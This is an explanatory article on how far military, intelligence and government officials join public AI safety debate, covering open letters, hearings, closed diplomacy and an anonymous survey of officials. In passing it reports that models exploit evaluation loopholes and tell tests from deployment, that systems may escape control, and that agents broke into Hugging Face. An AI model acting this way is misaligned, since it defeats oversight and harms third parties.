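# Military and government participation in public AI safety discussions

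## What is a public AI safety discussion, and which officials could join it?

AI safety is the work and debate on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Much of the debate is public. Researchers, company executives and campaigners publish warnings and proposals, governments hold summits, and parliaments call witnesses. Armed forces buy and use AI, and defence and intelligence departments spend much of their time planning for catastrophe, so one might expect their people to take a visible part. Checking whether they do requires knowing what counts as an AI safety discussion, which officials could have joined it, and how much an official must do to count as taking part.

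What counts as AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They write that many researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but that in practice the field tends to reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and to treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. How the field is defined affects whom others regard as an expert and invite into political conversations.

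The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that began with the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, malfunctions include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

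*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects several definitions of loss of control: human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, the system operates outside human control, or it actively undermines that control. Most of the discussion concerns a takeover by capable AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The paper also cites an argument that no definition is yet precise enough to act on, and that severity and persistence are better measures. By those measures, a drone that stops responding to its operator for ten minutes and then lands in a field is a brief loss of control that does little harm.

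People also disagree about whether military AI belongs in the AI safety discussion. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants AI weapons at the centre of it. On that view, a defence ministry that explains how it tests targeting software is contributing to AI safety. Someone who uses the term only for future systems that escape human control would say the ministry is discussing a different subject.

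### Two meanings of "safe"

Military test engineers use "safety" in an older sense. For them, system safety is the engineering practice of testing and certifying that equipment meets a set risk level. The main text at the US Department of Defense (which has used Department of War as a secondary title since September 2025) is its standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a version amended in September 2023 as current.

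The 2012 text defines safety as freedom from conditions that can kill, injure or sicken people, destroy equipment or damage the environment. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes such harm. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A risk is acceptable when the official with authority over it will accept it without further mitigation.

An imaginary drone carries a small warhead, recognises vehicles with an AI model and follows a route that an AI planner chooses. The test engineer starts by listing hazards, such as the drone flying into its launch crew, leaving the test range or releasing the warhead in the wrong place. Under the standard, any mishap that could kill someone, or cost $10 million or more, is "catastrophic". If the engineer rates such a mishap "remote" (unlikely, but possible in the life of the drone), the risk level is Serious. If it is "improbable",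 which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, the level drops to Medium. Before the drone exposes anyone to a known hazard, the responsible official must formally accept the remaining risk, and a representative of the users must agree if that risk is Serious or High.

If the drone then destroys the enemy vehicle its operators sent it to destroy, that is not a mishap, because they intended the harm.

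The Department of Defense standard treats software separately, on the ground that engineers can't estimate its failure rate from historical data as they can for a bolt or a pump. It sorts software into five categories by how much control the software has. The highest, "autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention before a mishap. If our drone falls into that category and could kill someone by accident, engineers must analyse its software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as High and decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The older practice therefore covers autonomy, but it is harder to apply to a trained model, whose behaviour depends mostly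 on millions of learned numbers and very little on code that an engineer can read.

An AI safety researcher looking at the same drone would have different concerns, such as whether the planner was trained on a score that only roughly matches what its developers want, so that it learns to score well while doing the mission badly. The researcher would also ask whether it would obey an order to come home. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean record on the test range might be weak evidence of how the planner would behave elsewhere. If the planner is a general-purpose model, the researcher would also ask what somebody else could do with a stolen copy.

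The engineer and the researcher can therefore disagree about whether a drone is safe. The engineer may certify a drone whose planner the researcher distrusts. The engineer may also ground a drone because its battery catches fire, while the researcher has no complaint about it because its simple image classifier poses no risk of AI takeover.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of thing can be safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes safety as an emergent property of a whole system, including the people in it, and notes that accidents can happen even when every component works to its specification. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly objects that the technical methods reviewed in the first International AI Safety Report make a model's outputs more reliable, but a reliable model can do harm and an unreliable one can be harmless if the surrounding system catches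 its errors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which accuses AI companies of weakening the older meaning of safety, compares AI to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general. An engineer who hears that a model is "safe" will want to know what it is for and where it will operate.

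Engineers also separate what a system must achieve from what it must avoid. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls these system requirements and safety requirements, and argues that work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions) confuses the two. For the drone, finding the right vehicle is a system requirement and keeping clear of the launch crew is a safety requirement, so a drone that does what its operators want may still endanger the people beside it.

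The term "AI safety" also causes confusion when harm is deliberate. In traditional engineering usage, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), safety means protection from unintentional harm and security means protection from attack. If an enemy hijacks the drone, a test engineer would probably call that a security failure. In the public debate, catastrophic misuse counts as an AI safety issue, although official names vary and the British body that works on these risks is called the AI Security Institute. An officer could therefore work on these risks for a whole career without using the phrase "AI safety".

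### Where the public discussion takes place

Most public AI safety discussion takes place in open letters, summits, parliamentary hearings, conferences, published reports and press statements. An official's absence means something different in each.

Anyone can search an open letter's list of signatories. But the organisers decide whom to approach, so a general whose name is missing may have refused to sign or may never have been asked. At a summit, the host sets the agenda and each government chooses its delegation. A list of the countries that attended does not show which ministries they sent. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026.

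Parliamentary hearings are less voluntary because the committee picks the witnesses. An official who would never offer a conference talk on AI may have to answer questions in open session. Conference programmes list the speakers but not the audience. A press statement gives the position a department has chosen to publish, which may differ from what its staff think.

Participation is often easiest to check in published reports, because they list their contributors. The *International AI Safety Report* lists its chair, writers, advisers and secretariat, and it drew on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition includes forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for railways, broadcasting, electronics and information technology.

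### The officials who might take part

A serving official is someone who currently works for a government or its armed forces and must follow their rules on speech. Serving officials fall into four groups, and former officials form a fifth.

| Group | Who belongs to it | How freely they can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officers | Members of the armed forces on active service | They usually need approval to speak in an official role, and must take care that private opinions do not sound like policy |
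| Civilian defence officials | Defence ministers, political appointees, and the civil servants and scientists of defence ministries | Ministers speak for the government; their staff need clearance much as officers do |
| Intelligence officials | Staff of intelligence and security agencies | Least freely of all: secrecy covers most of their work and often their names, so agency heads do much of the public speaking |
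| Officials of civilian ministries | Ministers and staff responsible for science, technology, trade or foreign affairs, and the staff of most AI safety institutes | Staff need clearance too, but for many of them explaining AI policy in public is part of the job |
| Retired figures | Former officers and former officials from any of the other groups | They need no approval for each appearance, though they must still keep secrets, and they cannot speak for the government |

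The approval rules differ between countries and departments, so the last column gives only a rough ordering.

AI safety institutes, whatever their current names, are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. They do not all cover the same risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the Korean institute includes loss of control in its mandate. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Soldiers and intelligence officers also study these threats, but a scientist who discusses them for the American centre speaks for a civilian body.

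Retired figures cause the most confusion. An audience may assume that a retired general or admiral speaks for the armed forces, when the service he left may disagree with him or have no position. Retired defence figures also include people who held civilian office, such as William Perry, a former US secretary of defense. The sensible rule is to classify people by the post they hold when they speak, so a general who signs a letter the month after leaving the army counts as a retired figure.

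### From attending to committing a government

The lowest level of participation is attendance, where an official sits in the audience, listens and perhaps talks informally with other people there. The Pentagon's term "external engagement" covers both attending and speaking at events hosted by organizations outside the federal government.

Giving technical help involves officials slightly more than attending does. The government nominees on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* read drafts and commented on them. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A country can therefore nominate someone to such a panel without endorsing anything in the report.

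Speaking in an official role is a bigger step, because listeners can attribute the words to the department. A colonel may also give a talk in a personal capacity, with a disclaimer that the views are not the department's. Signing a statement means endorsing a text that others have usually drafted, with less room for qualifications than in a speech. The strongest form of participation is committing a government, as ministers or their authorised representatives do when they agree a summit declaration, though even that may be a political promise with no legal force.

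A higher-ranking official does not always participate at a higher level. A junior diplomat acting on instructions can commit a country to a text, while a four-star general who signs an open letter in a personal capacity commits only himself. A claim that "the military was there" could refer to any of these levels, so it is weak evidence until the reader knows which.

### Closed meetings

An official who takes no part in public discussions of AI can still be active in private ones. Journalists and foreign governments may mistake a stray public remark for a new policy, and that risk is lower in a closed meeting.

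Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. The United States Institute of Peace uses "Track 1" for official talks between governments. In Track 1.5 talks, government officials take part unofficially alongside private experts. Track 2 talks have no government participants. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981, though people had been holding such talks for much longer.

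Track 1.5 appeals to officials because they can go beyond their government's talking points, try out an idea and hear how the other side takes it before it becomes policy. The talks can also continue when official ones break down. According to the USIP specialists, Track 2 conversations are sometimes more open because no official is in the room. Neither track can bind a government, so participants have to take what they learn back to their ministries in confidential briefings and memos, or to the public in speeches and articles. Sometimes talks change track. Those that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

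Retired officers fit easily into Track 2, because they know how defence officials think and no longer work for a ministry. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, by the NCAFP, an American foreign-policy organisation that convenes such talks, gives Perry's definition of Track 2 as a dialogue between non-officials that fills a gap in the official one. A meeting on military AI might therefore include several former generals without involving any government. In practice the tracks can be hard to tell apart, since a nominally private expert may come with something close to instructions from a ministry.

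Many closed meetings use the Chatham House rule, named after a London institute for international affairs. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for events at the research institute Resources for the Future, dates the rule's formal adoption to 1927. Under Chatham House's published wording, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. So a participant may repeat an argument about autonomous weapons but may not say that it came from somebody in a defence ministry. Chatham House says organisers may hold an event off the record if the rule is not strict enough.

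A count of officials based on programmes, transcripts and lists of signatories will miss those who spoke only under the rule against identifying participants. Other participants cannot correct the count without breaking that rule.

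## How much do military and government figures take part?

Serving officers hardly appear in the public record of the debate about advanced AI. A few retired officers and former defence officials do, and past and present legislators appear more often than either group. Most of the evidence comes from two open letters, which list their signatories' names and usually their jobs.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, asked people to endorse its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

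The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the best-known supporters. The statement gathered about 65,000 signatures within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

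Some letters provide no evidence of how much officials take part. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, is a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, so a serving officer could not have signed it. A 28 July 2026 copy of its list has 1,134 signatories, almost half of them from Anthropic.

In March 2025, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on how AI could improve the Pentagon's cyber capabilities.

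| Letter or hearing | Serving military | Retired military | Civilian officials | Legislators | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | None | None | Two serving; former officials include two from the Pentagon | Three | Job titles of several hundred signatories |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None named | One named | No serving official named; three former security officials named | Seven former members of the US Congress; several British and European parliamentarians | Names that the organiser and the press picked out of about 65,000 |
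| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not eligible | Not counted | Not eligible | Not eligible | Letter for company employees |
| Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, March 2025 | US Cyber Command experts, in closed session | Not counted | Not counted | Two senators at the opening | Start of the transcript, without the open session's witnesses |

### How far the counts can be trusted

The count for the 2023 statement is based on the job each signatory gave. "Civilian officials" means people who work for a national government, so it excludes United Nations and OECD staff and professors at state universities. The two serving officials are Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Eugenio Vargas Garcia, a technology diplomat at Brazil's consulate in San Francisco. The three legislators are the US congressman Ted Lieu and two members of the House of Lords, Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron.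 The former Pentagon civilians are Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, and Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy.

The result depends on the version of the list. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety page showed only 50 names, including Lieu and Tang but not Weber or Beall. A reader of that version would conclude that nobody from the Pentagon had signed.

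Job titles also leave out past service. Lieu is a retired Air Force Reserve colonel, but he signed as a congressman and counts as one. A title can make a former official look current, too. Hardin gives Jon Wolfsthal's title as special assistant to the president and senior director at the National Security Council, without the word "former". Wolfsthal worked there under Barack Obama, so taking the title at face value would add a serving White House official to the 2025 total.

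The figures for 2025 are less reliable than those for 2023 because they cover only publicised names. The institute would probably have publicised a serving general's signature, since it would have attracted press attention. But the 65,000 signatories probably include some lower-ranking soldiers, whom the highlights would leave out.

The table leaves out the serving congressman Don Beyer because he may not have signed the statement. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him among "comments by signers", but Beyer's comment urges developers and policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which suggests that he was describing a letter signed by others. The organiser's newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress and no current ones. Zvi also quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris, who said that he had signed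 alongside hundreds of "prominent NatSec leaders, AI scientists" and others. This could be misread as hundreds of national security leaders, but the press release names four people with that background.

Serving officers may also be absent only because nobody asked them to sign, not because they refused. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. The article describes the presence of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement, but it mentions no similar approach to the Pentagon.

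Counting signatories also leaves out officials who argue against a statement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the superintelligence statement as a "Stop AI" letter, according to Zvi. He was echoing Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House's science office. Ball objected that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. He also doubted that existing research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first.

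Some people who fear exposure may still sign a public letter if they can do so anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* accepted anonymous signatures, and 267 of its 1,134 signatories used that option. Organisers could offer officials the same protection, although readers would find it harder to check a letter from unnamed officers.

### The retired figures who speak

Mike Mullen is the most senior military figure to have signed either letter. He is a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the American armed forces, under George W. Bush and Obama. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed the same statement. Hardin's press release carries comments from more than a dozen people but none from Mullen or Rice, so it shows only that they agreed with a text of about thirty words.

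Wolfsthal rejected the idea of a struggle between "doomers" and optimists. He wrote that nobody should release a technology as smart and as lethal as humanity until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Beall wrote that when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, "prudence demands we listen".

Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, argued in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published that May, that artificial general intelligence was a greater challenge than nuclear threats or competition between great powers. He warned that the cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington had left legislators unprepared, and thought the United States might have only three years to act. He still wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and he also recommended export controls, talks with China and, if necessary, nationalisation.

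Beall signed both letters. The same few former American defence officials appear repeatedly in this debate, which makes their group look larger than it is.

Serving officials in Washington were taking the opposite position when Mullen and Rice signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week earlier. (The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) A Pentagon official who signed that month would have publicly contradicted the White House, a constraint that Mullen and Rice, as former officials, did not face.

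#### Jack Shanahan

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is the former officer whose opinions on both military AI and human extinction are easiest to document. He was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created in 2018 to speed up its use of AI.

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, commented on LinkedIn, and the AI researcher and critic Marcus reprinted the post with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan argued that no large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, should in its current form be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and called it "ludicrous even to suggest it."

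Shanahan was judging whether an existing product is fit for a particular use, which doesn't require any view on superintelligence. His phrase "in its current form" allows that a later model could be fit for that use. Whether his comment counts as part of AI safety depends on whether the subject includes military AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Shanahan is sceptical that AI's current trajectory will lead to that result, but he concedes that his view "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He considers the book valuable whether or not its central argument is right, because every transformative technology has brought both promise and peril. Since AI is advancing so quickly, he thinks now is the time to guard against worst-case outcomes,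 and he finds the book's proposals for global guardrails worth serious consideration.

These remarks appear in what seems to be a reader's comment below Marcus's article. They are written like an endorsement of the book, with Shanahan's rank and former post underneath. He accepts the case for precautions but openly doubts the prediction behind it. His doubt is the more informative part, because people who endorse books usually lean towards praise.

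#### A submariner's argument

In *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, Santomauro (2026) draws on his experience in the US submarine force. He lacks Mullen's prominence, and his column appeared in a small Nevada outlet in October, but it is useful because he applies a military safety practice directly to the control of advanced AI.

Santomauro sees surveillance, political coercion and war as the pressing dangers, and a race to build systems that match or exceed human ability as a bigger one behind them. He doubts that winning that race would matter much if nobody could reliably control the winning system. His model is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy created within months of losing the submarine *Thresher* and the 129 men aboard in 1963. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. He wants similar discipline for AI, including independent checks and audit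 trails that are hard to alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what a system did and who approved it.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because SUBSAFE inspectors certify something fairly specific: that a submarine will keep the water out and can recover if it floods. Nobody has yet written an equally clear requirement for an AI model that must remain under human control. Santomauro's proposal for an outside check does not depend on that, however. He points out that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and argues that this means little unless somebody outside the chain of command can verify it.

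### What serving defence officials discuss instead

At the start of the March 2025 hearing on how AI could enhance the Pentagon's cyber capabilities, Senator Mike Rounds said that the senators had just heard from experts in a closed session, and he named US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations on computer networks. People with military knowledge of AI were therefore advising legislators that afternoon, but the public could not hear them. The hearing's subject overlaps with AI safety where attackers misuse AI, but much less where a system escapes its operators' control. One hearing can't show how often military experts brief legislators in private.

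Conference programmes show a similar emphasis on using AI. *Cracking the Code* was a panel on AI and national security at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025. The speakers were Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's government business; and Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman who runs the Aspen Institute's congressional programme. None was a serving official, but the Pentagon had withdrawn its speakers from the forum shortly before it opened, so that year's speakers don't reliably show whom the organisers wanted.

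Chhabra described a contest with China for AI dominance in three parts: building the most advanced models, spreading them around the world and adopting them at home. He argued that the United States could win the first two and still suffer a "strategic surprise" if it adopted AI too slowly. He said adoption moves fastest when a combatant commander, an officer in charge of a major American command, starts using a system and tells everyone else to use it. This is secondhand evidence of what officers want to talk about, and it comes from a company that sells to the military. It is consistent with the agenda of the Senate hearing.

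Mulligan said that when she joined OpenAI, people at the company talked about risk almost all the time. By July 2025, about eighteen months later, they talked much more about what might happen if the country missed the opportunities. She considered this closer to the right balance, though a safety campaigner might reasonably see the shift as a problem.

Safety came up, mostly in connection with testing and oversight. Asked about AI on the battlefield, Mulligan advised against starting there and said the models needed more evaluation before anyone relied on them in war. She also thought the government should be able to examine frontier models before release, which at the time happened only occasionally and at the companies' initiative. Dent suggested that Congress set up a commission on regulating AI before a disaster. He also mentioned that 22 members of Congress had spent four days at an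 AI conference he had organised in May, a form of participation that would not appear in any list of signatories or witnesses.

Brookings' *A Conversation with Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026) records a March 2026 event with a similar mix of speakers. The listed panellists came from Brookings, the RAND Corporation and the University of Virginia, and none was a serving defence official. Kelly, the main guest, is a senator and retired Navy captain. Like Lieu, he would count as a legislator, although an audience may see him partly as a military figure.

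#### Exceptions

Some serving defence officials publicly address the gravest warnings about AI, if only to reject them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has rejected talk of extinction, for example. Serving officials who publicly endorse such warnings are harder to find.

The best candidate is *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Zweibelson from Marine Corps University Press. He expects artificial general intelligence within a decade or sooner, and argues that the "Free World" must both win the race to build it and avert existential risks that would remain for any winner. In his view, the military profession has to advise policymakers on both tasks. The signatories of the superintelligence statement, by contrast, want the race to stop. But Zweibelson accepts that beating a rival would not end the danger, which is the point on which many AI safety researchers would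 most want a military reader to agree with them.

Zweibelson is a retired Army officer who has since worked for US Space Command as a civilian. Whether the article counts as a serving official's contribution depends on the post he held when he wrote it. Either way, a professional journal differs from an open letter because an author can explore an argument at length for other military readers without asking the government to adopt it.

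He also writes that, until recently, strategists, military experts and foreign policy specialists could laugh at people who worried about such systems, and policymakers rolled their eyes. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that some officers were silent because they thought the subject was science fiction and had nothing they wished to say about it.

Defence readers now come across AI safety more often. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a November article in the trade publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, with AI speeding up research in a potentially runaway loop. Such coverage makes it harder to attribute an official's silence to ignorance, but it doesn't show what the official thinks, so anonymous surveys are a useful check on the public record.

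### Britain, continental Europe and China

British participation resembles American participation, but with fewer former defence figures. Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron signed the 2023 statement as members of the House of Lords. The astronomer Martin Rees, also a member, signed as a Cambridge professor, and James Phillips signed as a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology. No signatory listed a past or present post in the British armed forces or the Ministry of Defence. CBS News reported that British parliamentarians also signed the 2025 statement, but neither the organiser nor the press coverage names a British equivalent of Mullen.

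That difference may not mean much. The United States has a far larger defence establishment, so it has more retired officials to recruit, and the nonprofits behind both letters are American. The comparison also counts only signatures, so it would miss British officers who gave evidence to parliamentary committees.

The 2023 signatories from continental Europe included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Roberto Baldoni, who had run Italy's national cybersecurity agency. The signatory with the closest current tie to the military was probably Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of Helsing, a German company that develops AI for armed forces. He sells to defence ministries but doesn't report to one, which may be partly why he could sign.

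Chinese participation came from universities, research institutes and companies. The 2023 signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and researchers at the technology companies SenseTime and ByteDance. None of the Chinese signatories listed a post in a ministry or in the People's Liberation Army. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI executive Peng Zhang signed the superintelligence statement. Official and private roles are harder to separate here than in the American case, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body and Tsinghua is a state university. A Chinese professor who signs may be closer to the government than an American one, but the signature does not commit a ministry.

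## What do national security officials say about AI risk when they answer anonymously?

Confidential answers show that at least some officials who never mention the dangers of AI in public are worried about them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current officials, former officials and outside experts in 2026, and most put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. The institute did not publish separate results for serving officers, and the few surveys of officers elsewhere are about trusting AI in war, which is a different question.

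The institute announced the project in October 2025, writing in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* that there was little empirical research on how national security officials see advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in September as *AI and the Future of National Security*, with a foreword co-written by retired general Jack Shanahan.

### Who answered

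The institute sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, some only for specialists, and the institute offered $150 to each person who finished it. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. The institute promised to publish only combined results and unattributed quotations, so the answers were anonymous to readers but not necessarily to the institute.

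Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Within that group, 47% had served in the Pentagon, or about 45 people, four in ten of the whole sample. Others came from the State Department, the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The respondents included retired major generals and lieutenant generals.

Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch event that many respondents were currently serving in government and that her organisation had struggled to reach such people before (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But nobody has published how many were serving officials or military officers, and readers can't tell which answers came from serving officers and which from retired civilians.

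### What they expect

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will artificial general intelligence arrive? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
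| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The questionnaire defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents typically expected superintelligence about five years after AGI, although twenty said it would never follow.

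The median probability that respondents gave for AI escaping human control was 33%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that it would happen, but at least half of them put the chance at 33% or lower. The spread matters more than the median. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that answers clustered at both ends of the scale, so respondents don't share an estimate that they are keeping quiet about.

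Most respondents also gave a far lower probability to a catastrophe than to a loss of control, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period. They seem to think AI could escape human control without killing millions of people.

The officials worried more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. When asked for the three greatest AI threats to American national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third, at 39%. An official with these priorities could reasonably spend more time on enemy hackers than on loss of control.

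### What the 61% figure compares

Respondents were asked to estimate the risk of catastrophe and to give the highest risk they would accept. The institute's most quoted result is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit.

A respondent who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe but would accept at most 0.5% would count as above her limit. A colleague who thinks the chance is 15% but would accept 25% would count as below his, even though he thinks catastrophe is much more likely. The 61% is therefore the share of respondents who think the country is running more risk than it should, and it indicates little about how large they think that risk is.

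Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61% figure combines the first two groups, 34 people in total. Including the nine may overstate the share, because someone who estimated a 1% risk and would accept 4% could land in the same range for both answers even though the risk was below their limit. Without them the figure is 45%. Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write in the foreword that "a majority of respondents" were at or above their own threshold. The 34 people are a majority of those who gave definite answers to both questions, but less than a third of all respondents.

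### Private support for rules

Respondents were cautious without wanting to stop AI development. When asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Respondents agreed most that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons (96%), and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

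In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology said that the strong consensus for mandatory regulation in anonymous answers "has not translated into broad public calls for the same." That would mean officials are holding back opinions they already have, but the evidence is weaker than the remark suggests. Only the 42 people who chose to answer the cybersecurity section were asked about regulation, and the question was about the cyber risks of AI. While 93% favoured some kind of standard, only 26% picked mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Another 36% preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, and 31% preferred sector-specific standards alone. Some people in the last two groups may also have had binding rules in mind, but their answers don't establish this. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported the same result as a split over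 how to regulate.

Because the institute has kept the names of the 42 confidential, outsiders cannot check whether they have called for regulation in public. Some may be academics or former officials, whom no department prevents from speaking. If those people have also stayed quiet, rules on speaking publicly cannot fully explain the silence.

### How far the results can be trusted

The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably over-represents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Consistent with this, 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Inviting more people through the same networks would reproduce the same bias, although the foreword presents the sample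 size as a protection against bias in either direction. All the respondents were based in the United States.

The survey's funding is another reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in it. Its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called the findings a "wake up call for policymakers" in the press release and recommended policies at the launch. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions. Most respondents also put the risk of extinction below 1%, which is inconvenient for a campaign about extinction. Selection bias is probably a bigger problem, because an official who regards the Future of Life Institute as alarmist would have had little reason to spend 40 minutes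 on the survey.

The specialist results come from very few people, with 42 each for cybersecurity and nuclear weapons and 25 for chemical and biological weapons. In that last group, the 12% who thought AI favoured defence were three people. Seventeen respondents gave dates for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by a later year than their 50% chance. The institute kept their best guesses and dropped the rest.

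Percentages from a sample like this can show that worried officials exist, but not how common they are across the national security establishment. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance ...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) rightly counts the people who think AI may escape human control. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was negligible, more than a quarter of those invited would still have put it at 10% or higher, assuming that nearly all respondents answered the question. The survey closed just before it became known that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so respondents weren't reacting to the summer's most alarming news.

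### What officials know about AI

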